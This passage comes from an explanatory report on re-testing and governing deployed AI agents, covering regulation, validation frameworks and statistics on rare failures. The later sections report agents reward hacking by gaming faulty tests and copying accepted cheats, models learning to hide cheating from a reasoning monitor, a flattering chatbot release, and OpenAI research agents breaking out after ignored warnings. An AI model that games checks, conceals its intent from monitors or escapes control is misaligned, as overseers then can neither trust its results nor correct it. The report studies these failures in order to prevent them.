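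General-purpose agents raise a further problem because they usually have no assessed version to compare a change with. An office assistant given new tools might start doing work in a high-risk area that nobody deployed it for. CERRE wants the Commission to clarify who would be responsible. The Commission plans to issue guidelines on substantial modification.

Even a provider that wants to reassess its agent may not know when its supplier has changed something. CERRE finds that the Act contains little on how companies should notify each other of modifications. But the Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, and the provider could use that agreement to demand advance notice of model changes.

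Staged releases are legally uncertain too. If a company sends some of its users to an updated high-risk system, the authorities could regard this as research or as deployment of the new version. If they regarded it as deployment and the change was substantial, the company would need the new assessment before releasing the update to even 5% of users. The Act separately allows tests under real conditions, but it requires a registered test plan and the informed consent of the people involved.

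### Changes approved in advance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Congress gave it this power in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. Once the FDA has approved the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each.

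Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, a plan for changing AI software has three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes, explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each change, and assesses the benefits and risks. Suppose a device flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan could allow the manufacturer to release a version retrained on scans from new machines only if it still detects at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set. Detecting tumours as well would be a new use and need a new application.

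Only an agent that is a medical device can have such a plan, which excludes the refund agent and most agents that help organise drug trials. The plans also suit a manufacturer's own retraining better than a supplier's update. The FDA expects a plan to describe specific changes that the manufacturer can test, but a manufacturer knows little about a rented model's successor before it exists. The manufacturer could instead specify the tests that any successor must pass, but it is uncertain whether the FDA would accept such an open description.

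### Two proposals for regulated software

Existing rules give little detail on how to re-test an agent. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, compared seven groups of rules and standards, including the EU AI Act and FDA guidance on software. The rules and standards covered intended use, risk and change control fairly well, but set no minimum requirements for limiting an agent's autonomy, reconstructing its steps or controlling changes in how its parts work together.

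VITAL is a framework for agents in drug development. Most of its authors work for or with AstraZeneca, IQVIA and NVIDIA. An assessor first gives the agent a base score $A$, from 1 for retrieving information to 10 for an agent that changes its own decision rules, and then calculates

$$R = A \times M_{\text{reversibility}} \times M_{\text{transparency}} \times M_{\text{patient}}.$$

The first two multipliers range from 1 to 1.5 and rise when actions are hard to undo or explain. The third ranges from 1 to 3 and reflects possible harm to patients. A score below 5 is low risk, 5 to 10 moderate, 10 to 20 high, 20 to 35 very high, and above 35 critical. An agent that could affect which patients may join a trial counts as at least high risk, whatever its score.

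Companies outside medicine can replace the patient multiplier with one for their own field. The refund agent carries out approved actions within set limits, so $A = 7$. If its traces are clear and the sums are too small to raise the last multiplier, only the reversibility multiplier changes the score. The result is $7 \times 1.5 = 10.5$, or high risk, if the assessor considers payments hard to undo, and $7 \times 1.25 = 8.75$, or moderate risk, if the assessor considers them partly reversible because the shop can ask for its money back.

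Burugupalli and colleagues found similar sensitivity in their own examples. When they moved the multipliers closer together, three of the four agents they scored dropped by one category. They call the numbers illustrative and advise each organisation to set its own.

The category determines how much testing and documentation an agent needs. A team revalidates the agent after a material change to its models, prompts, data sources, tools, permissions or intended use, or to the way its components work together. The team may reuse older evidence if it came from a similar enough use and configuration and no later change has made it outdated. Quality and governance staff approve the revalidation rules and the remaining risk, while the company running the trial stays accountable for how it uses the agent.

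The framework is based on 113 documents, 18 interviews and four applications, two of them to existing AstraZeneca systems. This is evidence that people can carry out the procedure, but not that the procedure catches more failures. What makes a change "material" is also unresolved. The group plans a 12-to-18-month trial to measure, among other things, how often assessors agree on the category. It also suggests making known changes to a system and checking whether assessors who don't know which changes matter ask for more testing in the right cases.

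*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) gives more concrete triggers. A team reruns its regression suite whenever it changes the model, the prompt templates or the document ranking, or makes a major update to the documents. The tests check for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of private data and unequal treatment of groups, but don't require responses to keep the same wording.

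The amount of re-testing depends on the change. A new model supplier or a wider range of tasks might call for the full test suite and new attempts to provoke failures, while a minor prompt edit might need only selected tests and monitoring. But a small edit can do measurable harm, as Anthropic's one-line brevity instruction did.

Zhou based the January 2026 proposal on earlier research and on experience with one assistant, which answers questions about clinical research software. Nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations, and it sets no thresholds for passing. Its list of triggers doesn't mention changes to tools or live databases, because that assistant mainly answers questions. The new meaning of the `date` field would therefore not have triggered any tests. Under VITAL, the new meaning would count as a changed data source, but only if the order team had told someone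 about it.

### Amazon's maturity levels

Companies outside these laws can follow voluntary guidance. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes five levels of maturity for testing agents:

| Level | Testing | Approval | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Once, mostly on easy cases | Informal emails or chats | Manual and untested |
| 2. Emerging | Automated tests of the main parts, evaluations at milestones | At least two risk levels | Written procedure for each agent |
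| 3. Defined | Tests from single parts to shadow runs, continuous evaluation | Depends on how much a change affects | Automated and regularly practised |
| 4. Proactive | Shadow runs for every significant release, scoring of live samples | Business owners and specialists review increases in autonomy | Starts automatically when scores fall |
| 5. Optimized | The company's own scoring tools, updated with the agent | Code applies the approval rules | "Provably correct", practised every quarter |

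AWS warns against sending every change through the same review. A thorough board review delays minor edits, while a routine signature can let through a change that gives the agent much more freedom. AWS's levels are useful for finding gaps, such as a rollback that nobody has practised, but AWS gives no evidence that companies at higher levels have fewer incidents. It also sells some of the tools named in them.

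### A new model for the refund agent

Suppose the shop's supplier announces a new version of its model and will switch off the old one in 60 days. The EU's high-risk rules don't apply to refunds, so the shop sets its own procedure. Because the agent can spend money, the shop treats it as high risk and runs the full regression suite. A risk-based plan might look like this:

| What could change | Re-test | Sign-off |
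|---|---|---|
| Format of tool calls | Automated tests of the harness and `issue_refund` | Engineer |
| Reading orders and applying the policy | Old and new versions on the same tasks, plus held-back variants | Engineer and head of customer service |
| Refusals and transfers to employees | Customers who press for forbidden refunds, requests above €100 | A tester from outside the development team |
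| Use of notes the old model wrote | Returning customers, including some with outdated notes | Engineer |
| Results with real customers | 5% of conversations, with a daily comparison against delivery records | Head of finance, before the share increases |

The code that enforces the 30-day limit hasn't changed, so instead of repeating all its tests, the shop only has to confirm that the new model still calls it correctly. If an LLM judge also uses the retiring model, the team must compare the new judge with human decisions, or it could mistake a change in scoring for a change in the agent.

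If the tests take 14 days and the first stage of the release takes 28, the shop has 18 days left to repair anything that fails. It can't return to the old model after day 60, so it should decide in advance who will handle refunds if repairs take longer. It should not raise the €100 limit at the same time, because making both changes together would obscure the cause of any new failures. The head of finance should approve a higher limit separately, since it would give the agent more freedom.

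A hiring agent built on the same model would need a further check once the high-risk rules apply. If the provider had planned for new models in the first conformity assessment and set limits on their accuracy and on differences between groups of applicants, it could argue that a replacement within those limits was not a substantial modification. Without such a plan, the provider might have to reassess the agent before using the new model.

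### Do these duties delay urgent fixes?

When ChatGPT began flattering its users in April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night. A law requiring two weeks of validation before any prompt change would have delayed that first repair by two weeks. CERRE also fears that a broad definition of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems, and wants routine updates to remain exempt. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave its series support or input, and a narrow definition would suit companies that update their software often. The concern is still reasonable, though CERRE doesn't measure how much delay the rules would cause.

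Defenders of these duties can reply that a hurried repair can add a new fault, and that a company rarely has to choose between a full validation and leaving a dangerous agent running. It can restrict the agent, switch it off or restore a version it has already validated. A company that must inform authorities before altering a system doesn't have to wait for their permission, and it can save the traces and the faulty version in the meantime. Under FDA guidance from 2017, a software change made only to return a device to its cleared specification usually needs no new application.

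This reply is convincing when the company has a good earlier version or can do without the agent for a while. It is weaker for a hospital, where switching off an alarm system may endanger patients. It also fails when the specification is wrong, as in the lamp refund, or when the supplier has retired the old model. For these cases, a company can agree on an emergency procedure in advance: two named people approve the smallest repair that stops the harm, and the team runs the tests most relevant to the fault before release and completes the rest of the validation within a fixed number of days.

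Exempting routine updates creates a different risk, because many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose an update to a hiring agent counts as routine if it lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. Ten updates that each lowered accuracy by 0.8 points would make the agent 8 points less accurate without ever requiring a new assessment. CERRE therefore suggests that authorities consider periodic reviews that compare the current system with the one originally assessed.

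## How much do these cycles improve reliability, and what do they miss?

A law can make a company monitor and re-test its agent, but that may not make the agent fail less often. The best evidence would come from studies that follow agents in daily use for months and record how many failures occur, how long each repair takes and how many failures recur. Very few published studies do this. Many test agents only on benchmarks. In IBM's study, for example, prompt changes made with AgentFixer raised average benchmark success by three or four points.

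### A four-month pilot

*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes one of the few cases in which teams went through the cycle repeatedly. From September 2025 to January 2026, 18 engineers in three teams used the AgentEval software while developing agents for customer service, data analysis and document processing. The software links each step of a trace to the earlier steps it depends on, and an LLM judge scores every step from 1 to 5. When a step scores badly, the software attributes the failure to a step it depends on if that step also scored badly. If none did, it marks the step itself as the root cause.

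In a pilot, AgentEval raised 23 alerts about possible regressions before release. The teams judged 8 of them genuine, 12 borderline and 3 false. In an earlier simulation with deliberately altered agents, 88% of its alerts were correct. The pilot's share is close to that, at 87%, only if the borderline alerts count as correct. If they count as incorrect, the share is 35%.

Some of the alerts were clearly useful. One followed a supplier's model update that had made the data agent's database queries worse. In another case, a change raised the document agent's average score by 2 points but lowered its score on long documents by 11 points, a drop that showed up only in the set of unusual test cases.

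The teams changed an agent's configuration 14 times because of what they found, and Guo and colleagues report these results:

| Measure | Before | With AgentEval | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, customer service | 31% | 18% | AgentEval's test suite |
| Failure rate, data analysis | 27% | 15% | AgentEval's test suite |
| Median time to find a cause | 4.2 hours | 22 minutes | A survey, then system logs |

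The lower failure rates are unlikely to be due to chance if they come from the 150 test cases that the paper describes for each agent. But the engineers used the same test suite to find the faults, so some of the gain may come from overfitting. The paper gives no failure rates for real customers, and it gives none at all for the document agent.

In customer service, 8 of the 13 points by which the failure rate fell came from fixing one bug, which had cut off part of the text when the agent looked up a policy. A team can't expect to find a bug like that every few months. The agents also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, now old models, and a newer model might have removed some of the other failures without any validation cycles. The pilot had no comparison group that could separate these effects.

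The two times in the table measure different things. The first comes from 12 engineers' recollections of 47 incidents and probably includes time spent talking to colleagues. The second runs from an alert to the first change in the code, so it may leave out the early investigation. It is also unclear how the logs could contain 156 such intervals when the pilot had only 23 regression alerts and 14 configuration changes. Diagnosis probably got faster, since all three teams improved, but not necessarily eleven times faster.

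The strongest result is in detecting failures, where AgentEval caught 89% of the 195 steps that human experts had marked as failing in 150 traces. A judge that saw only the final output caught 41%. Part of this gap was inevitable, because that judge could notice an earlier mistake only if it spoiled the final output. Some of the extra mistakes that AgentEval caught may therefore never have affected a customer.

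### What other field studies measured

The survey by Ge and colleagues suggests that even this pilot is unusual. Its 355 papers contain 570 contributions to agent engineering, such as new methods or tools, and researchers evaluated 517 of them directly. For 464 of those 517, the strongest evidence was a bounded test, such as a benchmark, simulation or small prototype. Another 14 had evidence from real engineering work, and 23 had evidence from production use, observation over time or independent replication.

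| Stage of development | Contributions | Evaluated directly | Production use, observation over time or replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 26 | 20 | 0 |
| Testing | 264 | 242 | 5 |
| Maintenance | 54 | 47 | 9 |
| All five stages | 570 | 517 | 23 |

Maintenance, which includes monitoring, diagnosis and repair, has the highest share in the last column. But its nine contributions come from only seven studies, and some of those were short. Wink, for example, adds corrective guidance when it detects that an agent is misbehaving, and a 15-day live test compared runs with and without this guidance. An LLM judge counted a run as recovered if the misbehaviour didn't return within the next 15 steps and the agent made clear progress. This measures recurrence over a very short time, but not whether the agent finished its task or misbehaved again later.

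Observing agents for longer doesn't help much if nobody records the data needed to evaluate drift detection and repairs. NEXUS collected events from agents for about ten weeks, but its pilot on real traces contained only 15 production tasks. No labels showed which of these had drifted, so the pilot couldn't test the drift detector. Another study linked reported problems with MCP tools to the code changes that fixed them. It counted the lines changed, but not how long each repair took or whether the problem came back.

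The bank Nubank comes closer to the full loop. It reported five customer-support deployments with versioned prompts, tests before release, gradual rollouts and transfers to human staff. Its process also includes a slower review, in which results from live use can lead to changes in the agent's architecture, but the published results don't trace any particular change through that review. Ge and colleagues found no implemented or tested case, in any of the 355 papers, of maintenance leading back to new requirements or a new architecture. The refund shop's best fix for the misread rug, letting customers pick the item from a list, was a change of this kind.

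The survey covers published research, and companies may have much better private records. Its gaps therefore leave it uncertain whether the loop works, but they aren't evidence that it fails.

Even a company with good records would need a lot of data to show that incidents had become rarer. Suppose the shop's new prompt halves the number of misread orders from eight to four a week. If incidents occur independently at rates $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level requires observation for

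$$t = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)}{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 12}{16} \approx 6 \text{ weeks}$$

before the change and another six after it. For a failure that falls from one in 10,000 runs to one in 20,000, the same formula gives about 470,000 runs on each side. By then the shop would probably have changed its model or its policy, and nobody could tell which change had helped.

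### Failures too rare to test for

Incidents are a poor way to learn about failures that are both rare and severe, because the first one may already do unacceptable damage. Tests made from ordinary requests are unlikely to reveal such failures beforehand. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, the chance that it appears at least once in a suite of 500 runs is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{500} \approx 4.9\%.$$

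A clean result is therefore only weak evidence of reliability. After $n$ runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is about $3/n$ for large $n$.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

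At the $3.58 per run that IBM paid for one of its agents, 30,000 runs would cost about $107,000, and the shop would have to repeat them after each important change. Yet an agent that runs 100,000 times a day would fail this way about ten times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones. If the failure depends on a condition the tests never include, such as a session left idle for an hour, more runs won't reveal it.

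Developers can find a rare failure with far fewer tests if they know which situation to test. Suppose one customer in 5,000 changes their bank details just before asking for a refund, and the agent then pays the old account half the time. The overall failure rate is one in 10,000, so the 500-run suite will probably miss the failure. But ten tests of this situation have a 99.9% chance of revealing it.

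Hazard analysis is a systematic way to find such situations before anything goes wrong. Ge and colleagues describe how Doshi and others adapted an existing hazard analysis method, STPA, for agents. Developers list the people the agent affects and what each could lose, then work out which actions could cause those losses. From these they derive rules about where information may go and in what order the agent may use its tools. The shop could start from the loss "money goes to the wrong account" and derive the rule that a refund to new bank details requires a fresh identity check. Code can enforce this rule, however rare the situation is. Doshi's group checked its own example, a calendar agent, with a formal model, but has not yet tested the method with developers or in real workflows.

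In *AGENTSAFE*, Khan, Joyce and Habiba (2025) propose turning such a list of risks into tests that an agent must take before release. The results contribute to a score for how much of the list the agent's safeguards cover. A high score would be reassuring about the listed risks, but it doesn't account for risks that nobody thought to list.

In red-teaming, testers try to make the agent fail, which can expose hazards that the developers overlooked. Because the testers choose difficult cases, their success rate doesn't show how often the agent will fail in normal use. If they succeed in 30 of 100 attempts, the shop learns that the failure is possible and perhaps how to prevent it, but not whether to expect it daily or once a decade.

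Near misses can help teams estimate how often failures happen. Suppose the code behind `issue_refund` stops 99 of every 100 dangerous payments that the agent attempts. If one in 10,000 runs still causes harm, about one in 100 runs contains an attempt. A 500-run suite would then include around five attempts, and almost certainly at least one. Many teams could collect this evidence easily by counting the actions that their checks block. The count would miss failures with other causes that get past every check, so an absence of near misses doesn't prove that the agent is safe.

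### Agents that pass the check without doing the task

An agent can also learn to pass a test in a way the test's author didn't intend. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code would fail. They could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code designed to pass the test, which their instructions forbade.

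In one set-up, only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams where they could see each other's submissions. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Just announcing a pass rule also had a large effect. When agents working alone were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not told this and had no earlier work to see.

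An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread. Of the agents that saw a cheat in the shared record, 34% went on to cheat, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always labeled "rejected". They may have copied it because it showed them how to pass a test that honest code could not pass.

This matters for teams that automate the loop, because a program that improves an agent often reads the results of earlier attempts. It may also be given a faulty test, such as the shop's old test that requires the agent to refuse a refund on a 45-day-old order, even though the refund period is now 60 days. A coding agent told to make every test pass might add a special case for that one order. If the shop recorded this edit as a successful repair, later agents might copy it.

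Vaid found that a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. A note above an honest agent's code in the shared record had almost no effect. Warnings also worked much less well after the record had accepted a cheat, when 82% of agents cheated despite them. The shop should therefore remove bad repairs from the record instead of marking them as rejected. It should also give agents a way to report a faulty test, count that report as a valid result, and let a person decide whether to change the test.

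The choice of model may matter even more. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and others in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a team can't assume one company's models are always more honest.

These experiments don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary use. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat. Cheating also didn't always spread. In networks of 256 agents, many cheated on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second.

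A team that trains its own model may also teach it to hide cheating if the team rewards it for passing a monitor. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained the model hard against it, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. The team should therefore keep at least one check out of training, just as it holds back some test cases while working on a fix.

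### Failures that nobody reports

A loop that starts with incidents can repair only the failures that someone notices, and users often say nothing about them, like the customer with the lamp. Companies can also stay silent about their own incidents. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made these incidents public in September 2026 and was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. The number of public incidents therefore depends on what companies choose to disclose as well as on how often their agents fail.

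Uneven reporting can also lead a team to adjust an agent in the wrong direction. Suppose the shop's agent makes 100 wrong payments and 20 wrong refusals a month. Customers report 2% of the wrong payments and half of the wrong refusals, so the team sees two wrong payments and ten wrong refusals. It will naturally make the agent more generous. Complaints then fall, but wrong payments, which were already the larger problem, increase.

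Better monitoring can raise the number of recorded incidents even when the agent fails less often. If the agent fails 100 times a month and the shop detects 30% of the failures, it records 30 incidents. If repairs then reduce the failures to 60 but new detectors find 70% of them, the shop records 42. A manager who looks only at that count may conclude that the agent has become less reliable.

Besides checking a random sample of runs, the shop can get a more accurate picture by comparing two independent sources. Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If the courier's records reveal 30 wrong refunds, a separate audit reveals 20, and 6 appear in both, the estimated total is

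$$N \approx \frac{30 \times 20}{6} = 100.$$

The two sources together found 44 different cases, so about 56 would remain undiscovered. This estimate is too low if both sources tend to find the same easy cases, and neither source can count a type of error it never records. The estimate would still be much better for the shop than assuming that 44 is the total.

### Warnings that nobody acts on

Sometimes monitoring detects a problem but doesn't prevent the failure. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff noticed warning signs from research agents in May and June but let the work continue until a serious incident in July. The release of the flattering GPT-4o and Anthropic's routing error, both in 2025, were milder cases of missed warnings.

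It is easy to criticise such decisions in hindsight, because people tend to remember the one warning that mattered and forget the many that didn't. In the example with 100,000 runs a day, only 8% of the alarms were real. An engineer who ignored every alarm would be right 92% of the time, and would still be making a bad decision if the possible harm were large. Suppose an alarm has an 8% chance of being real, the failure would cost €50,000, and sending all refunds to employees for a day would prevent it at a cost of €1,000. The expected loss from carrying on is

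$$0.08 \times €50{,}000 = €4{,}000,$$

so the shop should pause the agent, although the alarm is probably false. A team can do this calculation for its most dangerous types of failure before any alarm goes off, when nobody is under pressure to meet a deadline.

Warnings can also get lost between people. If a message has to pass through four employees and each forwards 80% of such messages, only 41% reach the person who can stop the agent. The engineer on call should therefore be allowed to pause the agent without asking. For actions that could do serious harm, Khan and colleagues want the software to stop and show a person the proposed action, the reason for it and its likely effects. The system would then record whether that person approved, changed or refused the action. Managers could later check how often staff overrule the agent and whether they have started approving everything.

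The diagnosis should also consider who made the decisions that led to a failure. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that investigators who concentrate on a model's behaviour can overlook the environment the company designed for it and the decisions of the company's managers. The paper is an opinion piece about official inquiries into OpenAI, but its point also applies to ordinary postmortems. If the shop's managers had postponed the item list to save money, "the model misread the order" would be an incomplete explanation of the next wrong refund.

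This demand is in some tension with the blameless postmortem. Employees who fear punishment may hide their mistakes, which would make under-reporting worse, but a company can't improve how it makes decisions if its reports leave out every human decision. The shop can record who received a warning, what they knew at the time and why they carried on, without using the record to punish an honest misjudgment. Employees should know in advance that this protection doesn't cover deliberately concealing a known danger.
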